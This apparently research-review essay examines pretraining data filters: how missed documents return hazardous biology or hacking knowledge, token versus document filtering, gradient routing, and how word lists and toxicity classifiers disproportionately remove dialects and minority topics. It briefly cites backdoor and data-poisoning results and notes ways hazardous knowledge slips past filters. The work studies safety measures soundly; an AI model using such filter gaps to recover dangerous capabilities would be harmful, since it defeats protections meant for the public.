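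Text models can presumably also combine harmless parts into harmful output. Insults use ordinary words, and a model that understands banking and persuasion could work out a good deal about fraud. Residual harm in a filtered text model is therefore weak evidence that the filter missed a large share of harmful documents. But the image experiment applies only partly to text models, because its generator relied on a text encoder, a component that turns the prompt into numbers, that other developers had already trained on other data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate of harmful output from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the remaining harm may have come from the original encoder, which the filter did not affect. A language model pretrained from scratch has no separately trained encoder.

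The experiment also measured how often models complied with requests for unsafe pictures more than how often they generally produced them. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. An equivalent text filter might change how a model answers people who ask for abusive text without visibly changing its answers to anyone else.

### Which harm curve fits, and what nobody has tested

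Both experiments that tested several doses fit the saturating curve better than the proportional or step-shaped one. In Graf's smallest model, the preference rose by about 0.6 points per hundred comments over the first 520 comments, but by only about 0.02 points per hundred between 5,200 and 52,000. The image results also level off, but they start from a baseline that no filter removes. They depend on the share of unsafe images, so the number of misses a developer can tolerate grows with the corpus, and a percentage cap on misses suits this kind of harm.

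*Layer of Truth* (2025) trained models further on false statements and found that the share of false answers rose steadily with the share of false text. Individual beliefs, however, flipped abruptly, and different facts flipped at different shares of false text. A missed document might therefore leave most of a model's beliefs unchanged but flip one that was already close to changing.

Tice's results don't determine a curve, because the model with more misaligned text behaved better than the other. For a broad disposition, the frequency formula predicts that the effect grows nearly in proportion to the number of misses at the doses a filter leaves behind, where harmless documents with the same context far outnumber them. Each miss then does about the same very small amount of damage, so this is the case in which assigning a fixed harm to each miss is accurate. This is still a prediction,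 because the language-model experiments on broad effects used much larger doses. Halder and colleagues, who measured general damage to a model's predictions, deliberately used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies.

The missing experiment would vary only the number of harmful documents that a real filter missed. A developer could run a filter, search the documents it kept for harmful ones, and set those aside. The developer would then train several models of the same size on the same corpus with 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of these documents put back, each in place of a harmless document of similar length and source. Repeating the series with a larger corpus would show whether any effect depends on the number of missed documents or their share of the corpus. Training each version with at least three random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

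Computing power is a modest obstacle. Tice's team put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so fifteen would cost around half a million dollars, and Graf's largest model took about nine hours on four machines. Finding the missed documents is harder. Collecting 100,000 would require a corpus with far more misses than the 8,200 in the example, and the search would overlook some. The overlooked documents would stay in every model's training data, including that of the model meant to have none. If harm levels off after a few misses, these could cause most of the harm in every model, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that misses are harmless.

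## How much hazardous knowledge returns through missed documents?

O'Brien and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the documents their biology filters missed by training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered versions of one corpus.

### What the biology filters left behind

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion mixed web pages with research papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer material. The one-stage filter used the word list alone, and the two-stage filter used the word list followed by the classifier. The one-stage filter removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% in the second phase. The four filtered models covered every pairing of a first-phase filter with a second-phase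 filter.

The team tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects close to biological weapons. The answers themselves are harmless, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The score is also easy to inflate, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together, and the team counts the option the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

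| First-phase filter | Last-phase filter | Proxy, options shown | Proxy, options hidden | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| One-stage | One-stage | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| One-stage | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | One-stage | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

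Filtering lowered the proxy average from 39.66% to about 30–31%, so the filtered models kept a third to two-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Most of that remaining lead comes from the version of the proxy with visible options. With the options hidden, the filtered models scored 24–27%, which is indistinguishable from chance given a sampling error of about 1.3 points.

The remaining lead could come from partial knowledge, enough to recognise a right answer but not to produce one. It could also come from guessing tricks, because questions that only two of the three models had guessed stayed in the test. One of the team's failed experiments points towards guessing tricks. To reduce the models' knowledge further, the team had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers with false facts and added the results to the training data, but proxy scores often rose. False papers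 can't teach correct answers, so the team suspects that biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the 30% is therefore probably not due to missed documents.

By the earlier estimate, the word list missed 72,000 to 440,000 targeted documents in the first phase. Even the lower figure is nearly 300 times the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor, yet the model showed no detectable hazardous knowledge when the answer options were hidden. Unlike the poisoned documents, the missed ones presumably covered thousands of different facts. They were also probably less technical than the documents the filter caught, because each contained at most one listed term.

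This result has two limitations. First, the word list came from the same collection of papers as the test questions, so the filter worked best on the material the test covers. A web page that explained a dangerous method in everyday words could pass the filter and teach the model something the test doesn't measure. Second, the unfiltered model was weak, because the team trained it only until it passed 50% on the original questions. A stronger model might learn more from the same missed documents.

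Hazardous knowledge can also return after training, when a model reads it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the target category. They report that a filtered model scored near chance when it answered from memory, but close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. If a model can search the web, a developer gains little by removing a document from the training data that the model could find and read anyway.

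### Whether over-filtering paid off

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and chose the threshold of 0.0105 based on the share of last-phase documents it removed, about 5%. They didn't derive it from a target recall, so it has no special meaning for another corpus. The same threshold would remove a smaller share of a corpus with less biology.

The extra removals gave no measurable protection. The model trained with the one-stage filter throughout scored 0.6 points lower on the proxy than the model trained with the two-stage filter throughout, a difference smaller than the sampling error of each average, which is roughly one point.

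The filters may have slightly reduced general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%. The two models with the two-stage filter in the last phase scored 44.8% and 43.9%, and the two with the one-stage filter scored 43.2%. Three of the four filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, almost entirely because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where one model gained seven points. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models average 58.3–59.2%, against 59.0% for the unfiltered model. The table has only one model per combination of filters, so the LAMBADA gain may be due to chance.

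On these numbers, the two-stage filter looks like the better choice because it removed about half as many documents from the last training phase for the same protection. Building and running it in both phases added only 0.83% to the compute used for training.

Results for a much looser filter would have been more informative. The team's model with the classifier threshold at 0.5 had only 0.94% of first-phase documents removed, but they seem never to have published a score for it. It isn't marked in their list of released models as one they tested in the main experiments, and it is missing from their table of results for the filtered models.

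About 3.9 million documents make up 0.94% of the corpus, almost exactly the number of targeted documents that the word list probably caught. If the classifier picked mostly targeted documents, the looser filter would catch about as many of them as the word list did while removing a ninth as many documents overall. O'Brien and colleagues expect better filters to remove far less data and work even better. But if the model's proxy score turned out to be near 40%, much of the hazardous knowledge would have to come from documents scoring between 0.0105 and 0.5, and over-filtering would look justified. The model is public, so anyone with a few graphics processors could run both versions of the test.

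### How quickly label errors weaken a filter

The four filters in the table are too similar to show how fast knowledge returns as misses increase. Rathi and Radford varied the errors directly. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects, especially biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They express a filter's strength as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the slowdown is 100.

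To simulate a worse classifier, they took the labels from their best one and flipped a random share *r* of them, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones dropped out. The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, which makes the total error rate

0.11 × (1 − *r*) + 0.89 × *r*.

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first small increases in error made the filter much weaker, and each further increase had less effect.

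A rough calculation gives a curve that resembles the saturating harm curve. A filter that misses 1% of the medical text reduces the amount the model reads 100-fold, and one that misses 2% reduces it 50-fold. If the model's medical knowledge depends on how much of this text it reads, that extra percentage point halves the filter's effect, while going from 50% to 51% missed hardly changes it.

Random flips spread the misses evenly over medicine, so the model sees a little of everything, whereas a real filter's misses cluster.

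### The price of a very low threshold

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can filter well if the developer lowers the threshold far enough. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much, but not all, of the rest. A large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left.

They tested this by lowering the threshold in steps and training models of increasing size at each step. With more aggressive filtering, larger models came closer to the goal of predicting medical text badly and other text well. However, all these runs used their best classifier, so the claim about bad classifiers is an extrapolation. A classifier that ranks documents badly would have to discard more harmless text to reach the same recall.

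The filtering also worsened performance on non-medical text. In a related comparison, filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. If a fifth of the tokens were medical, removing half of everything would mean losing at least three-eighths of the non-medical text. The developer can make up for some of that loss by training a larger model, but this takes more computing power.

Filtering should remove less harmless text overall when the target is rare. If harmful text makes up 0.1% of a corpus, a filter can remove twenty harmless tokens for every harmful one and still remove only about 2% of the corpus. But most of those harmless tokens would come from neighbouring subjects, which could lose a large share of their text.

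### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents allows high recall with less loss of harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter would have to discard all of those to remove every medical token. The document classifier they used flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical.

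Rathi and Radford give the example of an article that praises hydroponic farming for using little water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can drop those few words and keep the rest. They tried two ways of doing this. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but receives no training signal for predicting them. *Removal* also withholds the training signal, but it replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model doesn't read them.

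One study compared token and document filtering over a range of thresholds, using models of 521 million parameters. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering harmed biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

The 7,000 figure probably overstates the difference in knowledge. It measures how well a model predicts medical text, and a model never trained to predict medical words will do that badly even if it has absorbed medical facts. Rathi and Radford recognise this problem for loss masking, and they also gave the models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on one of the two sets. There was little difference on harmless subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology.

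When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source, but wrongly named salmonella and mould toxins as causes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model may have learned its partly correct answer from food-safety remarks in documents that weren't mainly about medicine.

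Choosing the filter with the higher F1 score would have meant choosing the wrong one here. The document classifier scored 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, but these scores measure performance on different tasks. A document classifier can correctly flag a document even when half the tokens removed with it are harmless.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internal features of another language model, keeping about 600 features that responded to medical content. Such features might not exist for a dangerous and specialised field, so Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse.

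Delaying the filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This medical knowledge evidently persisted through the remaining 60%, unlike the planted behaviours in the backdoor experiments, which faded under clean training. A developer who filters only the final, high-quality phase can't count on that phase to erase what the model learned earlier.

### Whether larger models learn from the few documents left

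Rathi and Radford's remedy relies on large models learning harmless subjects from less text. The same efficiency might let them learn hazardous subjects from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that filtering could become more effective as models grow, then less effective once models are capable enough to learn from a handful of examples.

But in their results for models up to 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. If larger models extracted much more from each missed document, the slowdown should have shrunk. The result is stronger because the slowdown grew even though the larger models trained on more text, and so on more missed medical text.

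But the slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and misuse depends on a model's absolute capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts an unfiltered model's error on medical text by 21% and a filtered model's by 13%. The filter counts as more effective at the larger scale because the gap between the models has grown, yet the larger filtered model still predicts medical text better than the smaller filtered one. In Rathi and Radford's curves, filtering likewise slowed the improvement in medical prediction with scale but didn't stop it.

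The models tested were also far smaller than current frontier models. O'Brien's models are nearly four times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest and still scored at chance with the options hidden, which is mildly reassuring. But they were all the same size, so they don't show how performance changes with scale. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Until such experiments measure absolute performance on the hazardous subject, a developer of a much larger model has reason to set a lower threshold than these results alone suggest.

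### Training methods that tolerate missed labels

An alternative is to make misses less harmful. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps harmful documents in the corpus but lets those labelled as harmful change only a small, reserved part of the network. When training ends, the developer sets that part to zero, which should delete most of what the model learned from those documents.

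Missed documents have no label, so training on them can change the whole network. But the reserved part has already specialised in their subject, and most of the changes tend to occur there. Deleting that part at the end then removes much of what the network learned from them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version that also switches off the reserved part while the model trains on documents confidently labelled harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The reserved part was about 3% of the network's attention heads and internal units. They varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabelled.

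With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. It improved more slowly with the new method, which removed Spanish better than filtering at every non-zero miss rate tested. The new method also made the model's English somewhat worse.

They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using labels from a real classifier. They compared the new method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, the new method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but it needed about 6% more computing power to reach that level.

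In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge from unlabelled documents leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew. If that trend continued, leakage would be less of a worry in larger models, but 64 million parameters is tiny. The method also does little to preserve the value of harmless documents labelled as harmful, because they mainly train the part of the network that the developer later deletes. Until that part is deleted, the complete model contains the hazardous knowledge and could be stolen.

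### A hacking score that barely fell

Removing material from training can also leave most of a capability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

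The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3.

Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training. The cuts therefore presumably applied to the later training, after K3 had already learned whatever it knew about hacking from pretraining, so this wasn't a test of a pretraining filter in the usual sense.

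Missed documents may not explain the remaining 81% either. The same post-training greatly improved the model's programming, and a model that can read unfamiliar code, find its bugs and write working programs has many of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. Even a filter that caught all text about attacks would leave those skills in place. To find out how much the missed documents contributed, Moonshot would have to retrain K3 from scratch without any text on attacks, then give it the same programming training.

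## What knowledge and whose language are lost when harmless documents are removed?

The word list that reduced hazardous knowledge in O'Brien's models also removed an estimated 30 million harmless documents, which were not a random sample of the corpus. Filters wrongly remove more text on subjects close to their target because it resembles harmful text, so a biosecurity filter removes more harmless microbiology than cookery. Scorers also give higher harm scores to documents containing words that were common in their harmful training examples, even when those words are used innocently.

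The loss in any one field is therefore

overall loss × (field's share of wrong removals ÷ field's share of harmless documents).

In the example corpus, the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents, or 4.1 million. Suppose microbiology makes up 0.5% of the harmless documents (about 2 million) but a quarter of the wrong removals (about 1 million). The filter then removes 50% of the harmless microbiology documents and about 0.75% of the other harmless documents. The real word list was similarly uneven, since it flagged more than half of the mostly biological papers in its test.

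### The word list behind C4

The best-documented case is C4, a large web corpus from 2020. Its developers deleted every page that contained any word from a "bad" words list, originally compiled to filter a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

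The team also estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a model trained on tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Document counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) show a similar result. The list cut the number of pages in African American English from about 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. Those 166,000 pages were about half a per cent of all the pages the list removed, so the loss can't be seen from the total alone.

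These removal rates include pages that really were pornographic or abusive, so they are not false-positive rates. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of deleted pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The dialect labels are also rough. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check texts the model had labelled with at least 90% confidence, and the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so part of the 42% is spam whose removal harms no community.

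The list also missed many inappropriate texts in the same dialect. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the surviving texts inappropriate for a model to produce. These texts often contained a listed word that the writer had disguised with asterisks or a different spelling. The speakers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance on this question, so the figure is approximate.

### How labels pass the problem on to classifiers

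Replacing a word list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help, because the classifier learns from human labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with this training data. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Also, because much real abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat those words as a sign of toxicity.

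In tests on GPT-2, one of the methods for reducing toxic output after pretraining raised the model's perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored C4 with Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that remained at three thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. If Perspective's scores are calibrated probabilities, as intended, then by Elkan's rule a threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a miss being only 19 times as bad as a wrong removal, yet it removed more than three-quarters of the documents.

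Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text tested, but some kinds more than others. The loss (the average prediction error per token) rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for those about women. Of the sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans were the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, but their loss rose the most.

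### Newer filters, and rates by group

Those experiments are old, but the C4 word list is still a common reference point. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones mostly describe their harm filters in general terms, if at all. They then ran seven published filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of people that each filter would remove. The table shows six of the filters. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

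| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (similarity to Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |

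Two of the classifiers removed mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men. Some of that difference is intended, because the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The absolute rates are low, and the quality filter removed far more mentions of every group than any harm filter did. A developer worried about whose mentions are removed should probably check the quality filter first. The study could count only people with Wikipedia entries, so it covers only well-known people.

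Dialect is a more serious problem for current filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. On average, 13 of them gave African American English lower scores than White-aligned English, so they are more likely to remove it.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond named people. It took web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged and compared how often each filter had flagged them. The C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The paper concludes that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but its figures support this mainly for the word list. The toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged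 20.5% of the transgender mentions and 23.0% of the cisgender ones, and Hatebase also flagged the transgender mentions less often. Because every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged, the rates don't show how much more likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be removed from a corpus than one about a cisgender person.

Two annotators then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The team had oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' precision on ordinary flagged text may be higher than the 11.5% found here. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts would lose health information if it were removed.

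### Fields next to the target

Filters that target hazardous knowledge put fields that share the target's vocabulary most at risk. When Chen and colleagues made their weapons filter more aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. But at the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in either.

That is good evidence about textbook science, but weaker evidence about the specialised knowledge nearest to weapons research. They measured the loss with chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam. They had also compared their candidate classifiers partly on harmless documents that a language model wrote in answer to similar questions, so the one they chose had already done well at sparing exam-level science. The exam is much less likely to cover how a laboratory decontaminates a room after a spill, or which vaccine strain suits which outbreak, and these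 topics are much closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

Rathi and Radford had to draw such a boundary around medicine. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments and virology but excludes epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare. A page on fever in infants uses many words from both medicine and childcare. Apart from biology, they grouped the harmless exam questions only into science and non-science, so a large loss of childcare knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

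### Why an average score misses the gap

MMLU has 57 subjects. If they count equally, a 20-point drop in one subject lowers a model's average by 0.35 points, which is easily mistaken for noise. If the model gets worse at understanding a dialect, its scores may not drop at all, since standard benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions.

Measuring loss on text about the affected group is better, but it can also mislead. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that discard a model's outputs instead of its training data. If such a filter accepts any given text with probability at least *ε*, the loss per token on a document of *n* tokens rises by at most

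ln(1/*ε*) / *n*.

Suppose the filter rejects 99% of the model's texts about female actors and accepts everything else. The system would then almost never write about female actors, yet the per-token loss on a 100-token text about one would rise by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046. They warn that likelihood measures can hide similar problems with training filters. A large gap in loss is still evidence of a problem, although there can be a problem even when the gap is small.

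A targeted test would start from the documents the filter removed. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) offers a useful way to define rare facts: write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and count the documents that mention both the subject and the object. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Sample the removed documents, have specialists pick out the harmless ones, and extract facts from them.
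2. Count the documents that support each fact before and after filtering.
3. Match each fact with one that was equally common before filtering but lost no documents.
4. Put questions on both sets to two models, one trained with the filter and one without.

If the filtered model does worse only on the first set, wrong removals are the likely cause. The two sets need to be matched for how rare their facts are, because models answer questions about rare facts less accurately even without filtering. About 800 questions per set would be enough to measure the difference between the two models to within roughly five percentage points.

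For dialect, the equivalent is the set of messages Xu and colleagues used in their tests, each written in two varieties of English with the same meaning. The developer would compare how much filtering worsens the model's responses to each version, and have speakers of the dialect judge the responses.

The questions should require written answers as well as multiple choice, because a model with a gap in its knowledge may write fluent nonsense instead of indicating the gap. When Rathi and Radford asked their document-filtered model how to tell a cold from Covid, its answer was that a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. They had removed medical documents on purpose, but removing a field by accident could have the same effect.

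### Does replacement text make up for the loss?

Developers have a reasonable reply to all this: they replace the removed text, and large models can learn a subject from whatever remains.

Replacing removed documents restores the number of tokens, but not necessarily the subject matter. In the microbiology example, about 1 million of the roughly 406 million documents the filter keeps are about microbiology, or 0.25%. If the developer replaces all 4.5 million removed documents with new ones put through the same filter, only about 11,000 of the replacements will be about microbiology, which is about 1% of the microbiology documents that were removed. To recover the rest, the developer has to seek out microbiology documents, as O'Brien and colleagues partly did in choosing their replacements.

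Welbl and colleagues' experiment suggests that repeating the kept text doesn't solve the problem either. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models with less data were trained on the same documents more often, but the gaps between groups still appeared.

The second half of the reply depends on how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that larger models have improved on average but still fail on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare facts, cites earlier findings that scaling up doesn't remove the difficulty and that models tend to confuse rare facts with better-known ones. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model seems to have made this mistake when asked about diabetic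 retinopathy, an eye disease. It described a shortage of insulin, which is diabetes itself.

No fixed number of documents guarantees that a model will learn a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured how recall varied with the number of times a model had encountered a fact, because a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found some learning even among facts with 1 to 10 mentions (a gain of 8%) and some forgetting among facts with more than 1,000 (a loss of 5.2%). Models can therefore learn rare facts, but are much less likely to.

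Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has probability *f*/(*f* + 30) of knowing a fact that appears in *f* documents, and that the filter removes half of the documents.

| Documents with the fact | Chance of knowing it before | Chance after losing half |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99% | 98% |
| 300 | 91% | 83% |
| 30 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% |

The developers' reply holds for common facts. Thousands of pages explain that handwashing prevents infection, and a model trained on half of them will still learn it. The largest drop in the table is for moderately rare facts, which the unfiltered model had an even chance of getting right. Its chance of getting the rarest facts right was already small, and filtering cuts it by almost half.

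The table is calculated as if the filter removes half of each fact's documents, but more facts could be lost in practice. If a fact appears in ten documents and the filter removes each independently with 50% probability, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. If all ten contain the same suspect term, the filter may remove all of them or none, and the chance approaches 50%. Handwashing advice is worded in many ways, so some of it will pass any filter, but an explanation of what a phlebovirus is almost has to include the word "phlebovirus", so having more copies gives little protection.

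The problem is worse for small languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, with the same upward trend in individual languages. Suppose a language has only 20,000 documents on the web, and a scorer trained on English wrongly removes 30% of them. The developer has no other documents to replace those 6,000. The model may still learn facts that also appear in English if it can transfer them between languages, but it probably won't learn local history and idiom. This is an inference from how models learn facts, not a measured effect of a harm filter.

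A model with a search tool can look up some missing facts, but it can't make up for poor understanding of a dialect in the same way, because it has to understand the user's question before it can search.

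## Does removing harmful text leave a model worse at recognising and refusing harm?

The losses described so far come from removing harmless documents. Some researchers argue that removing harmful ones also has a cost, because a model needs to have met harmful text in order to turn down requests for it. The argument has three steps:

1. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful.
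2. A model learns to recognise harm from examples.
3. A harm filter removes the examples.

If all three steps hold, even a filter that made no errors would leave a model worse at refusing. In Elkan's rule, anything the model learned about recognising harm from a harmful document would reduce *M*, the net cost of a miss. If that benefit outweighed the damage the document does, *M* would be negative, and the developer should keep the document even when it is certainly harmful.

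The question matters because developers often filter a corpus and then train the resulting model to refuse. Reflection, for example, filtered Beam's data for explicit content and personal information. It then trained one copy of the pretrained model for safety and another for capability, and distilled both into the final model.

Each step has a weak point. A model can recognise harm without refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally while complying with it. A model could also refuse everything on an unfamiliar subject without judging whether it is harmful. Harmless documents can supply examples of harm too, as when an encyclopaedia article on racism describes abuse. And real filters miss some harmful documents, including 8,200 in the example corpus.

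### Toxicity filters and the ability to spot toxic text

The older evidence concerns classifying toxic text, which is only the first step towards refusing. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 without its usual word-list filter, removing documents that Perspective scored above various toxicity thresholds. They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. Separately, they gave the models prompts likely to draw out toxic continuations. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all the documents.

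| Documents removed | Data kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it. This trade-off looks worthwhile at moderate thresholds, though the fall in toxic output may be overstated because Perspective scored both the training documents and the models' output. C4's word list was a worse option than the 0.5 threshold because it reduced recognition by the same amount but cut toxic output by only 26%.

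Most of the drop at the strictest threshold came from two test sets designed to fool classifiers. On the harder one, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on the other two sets it fell by less than two points. Filtering therefore seems to have hurt recognition of disguised abuse more than of plain abuse.

The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the data, but two other results suggest that this loss alone didn't make the models worse. Removing the least toxic documents improved recognition, and so did a quality filter that discarded more than half the data.

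The warning Mendu and colleagues cite, that aggressive filtering makes output more toxic, comes from this study. Its quality filters did make output more toxic, but its toxicity filters made it less toxic.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided shrinking the corpus by adding toxic text to a fixed set of clean text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and others on the same text plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 5% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

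Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is heavily entangled with something useful, suppressing it also damages the useful concept. In a tiny network with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell towards theirs as the team gave the network more examples of it.

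The language models' results were consistent with this. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activations detected toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. The models trained with more 4chan data were also better at detecting toxic text themselves.

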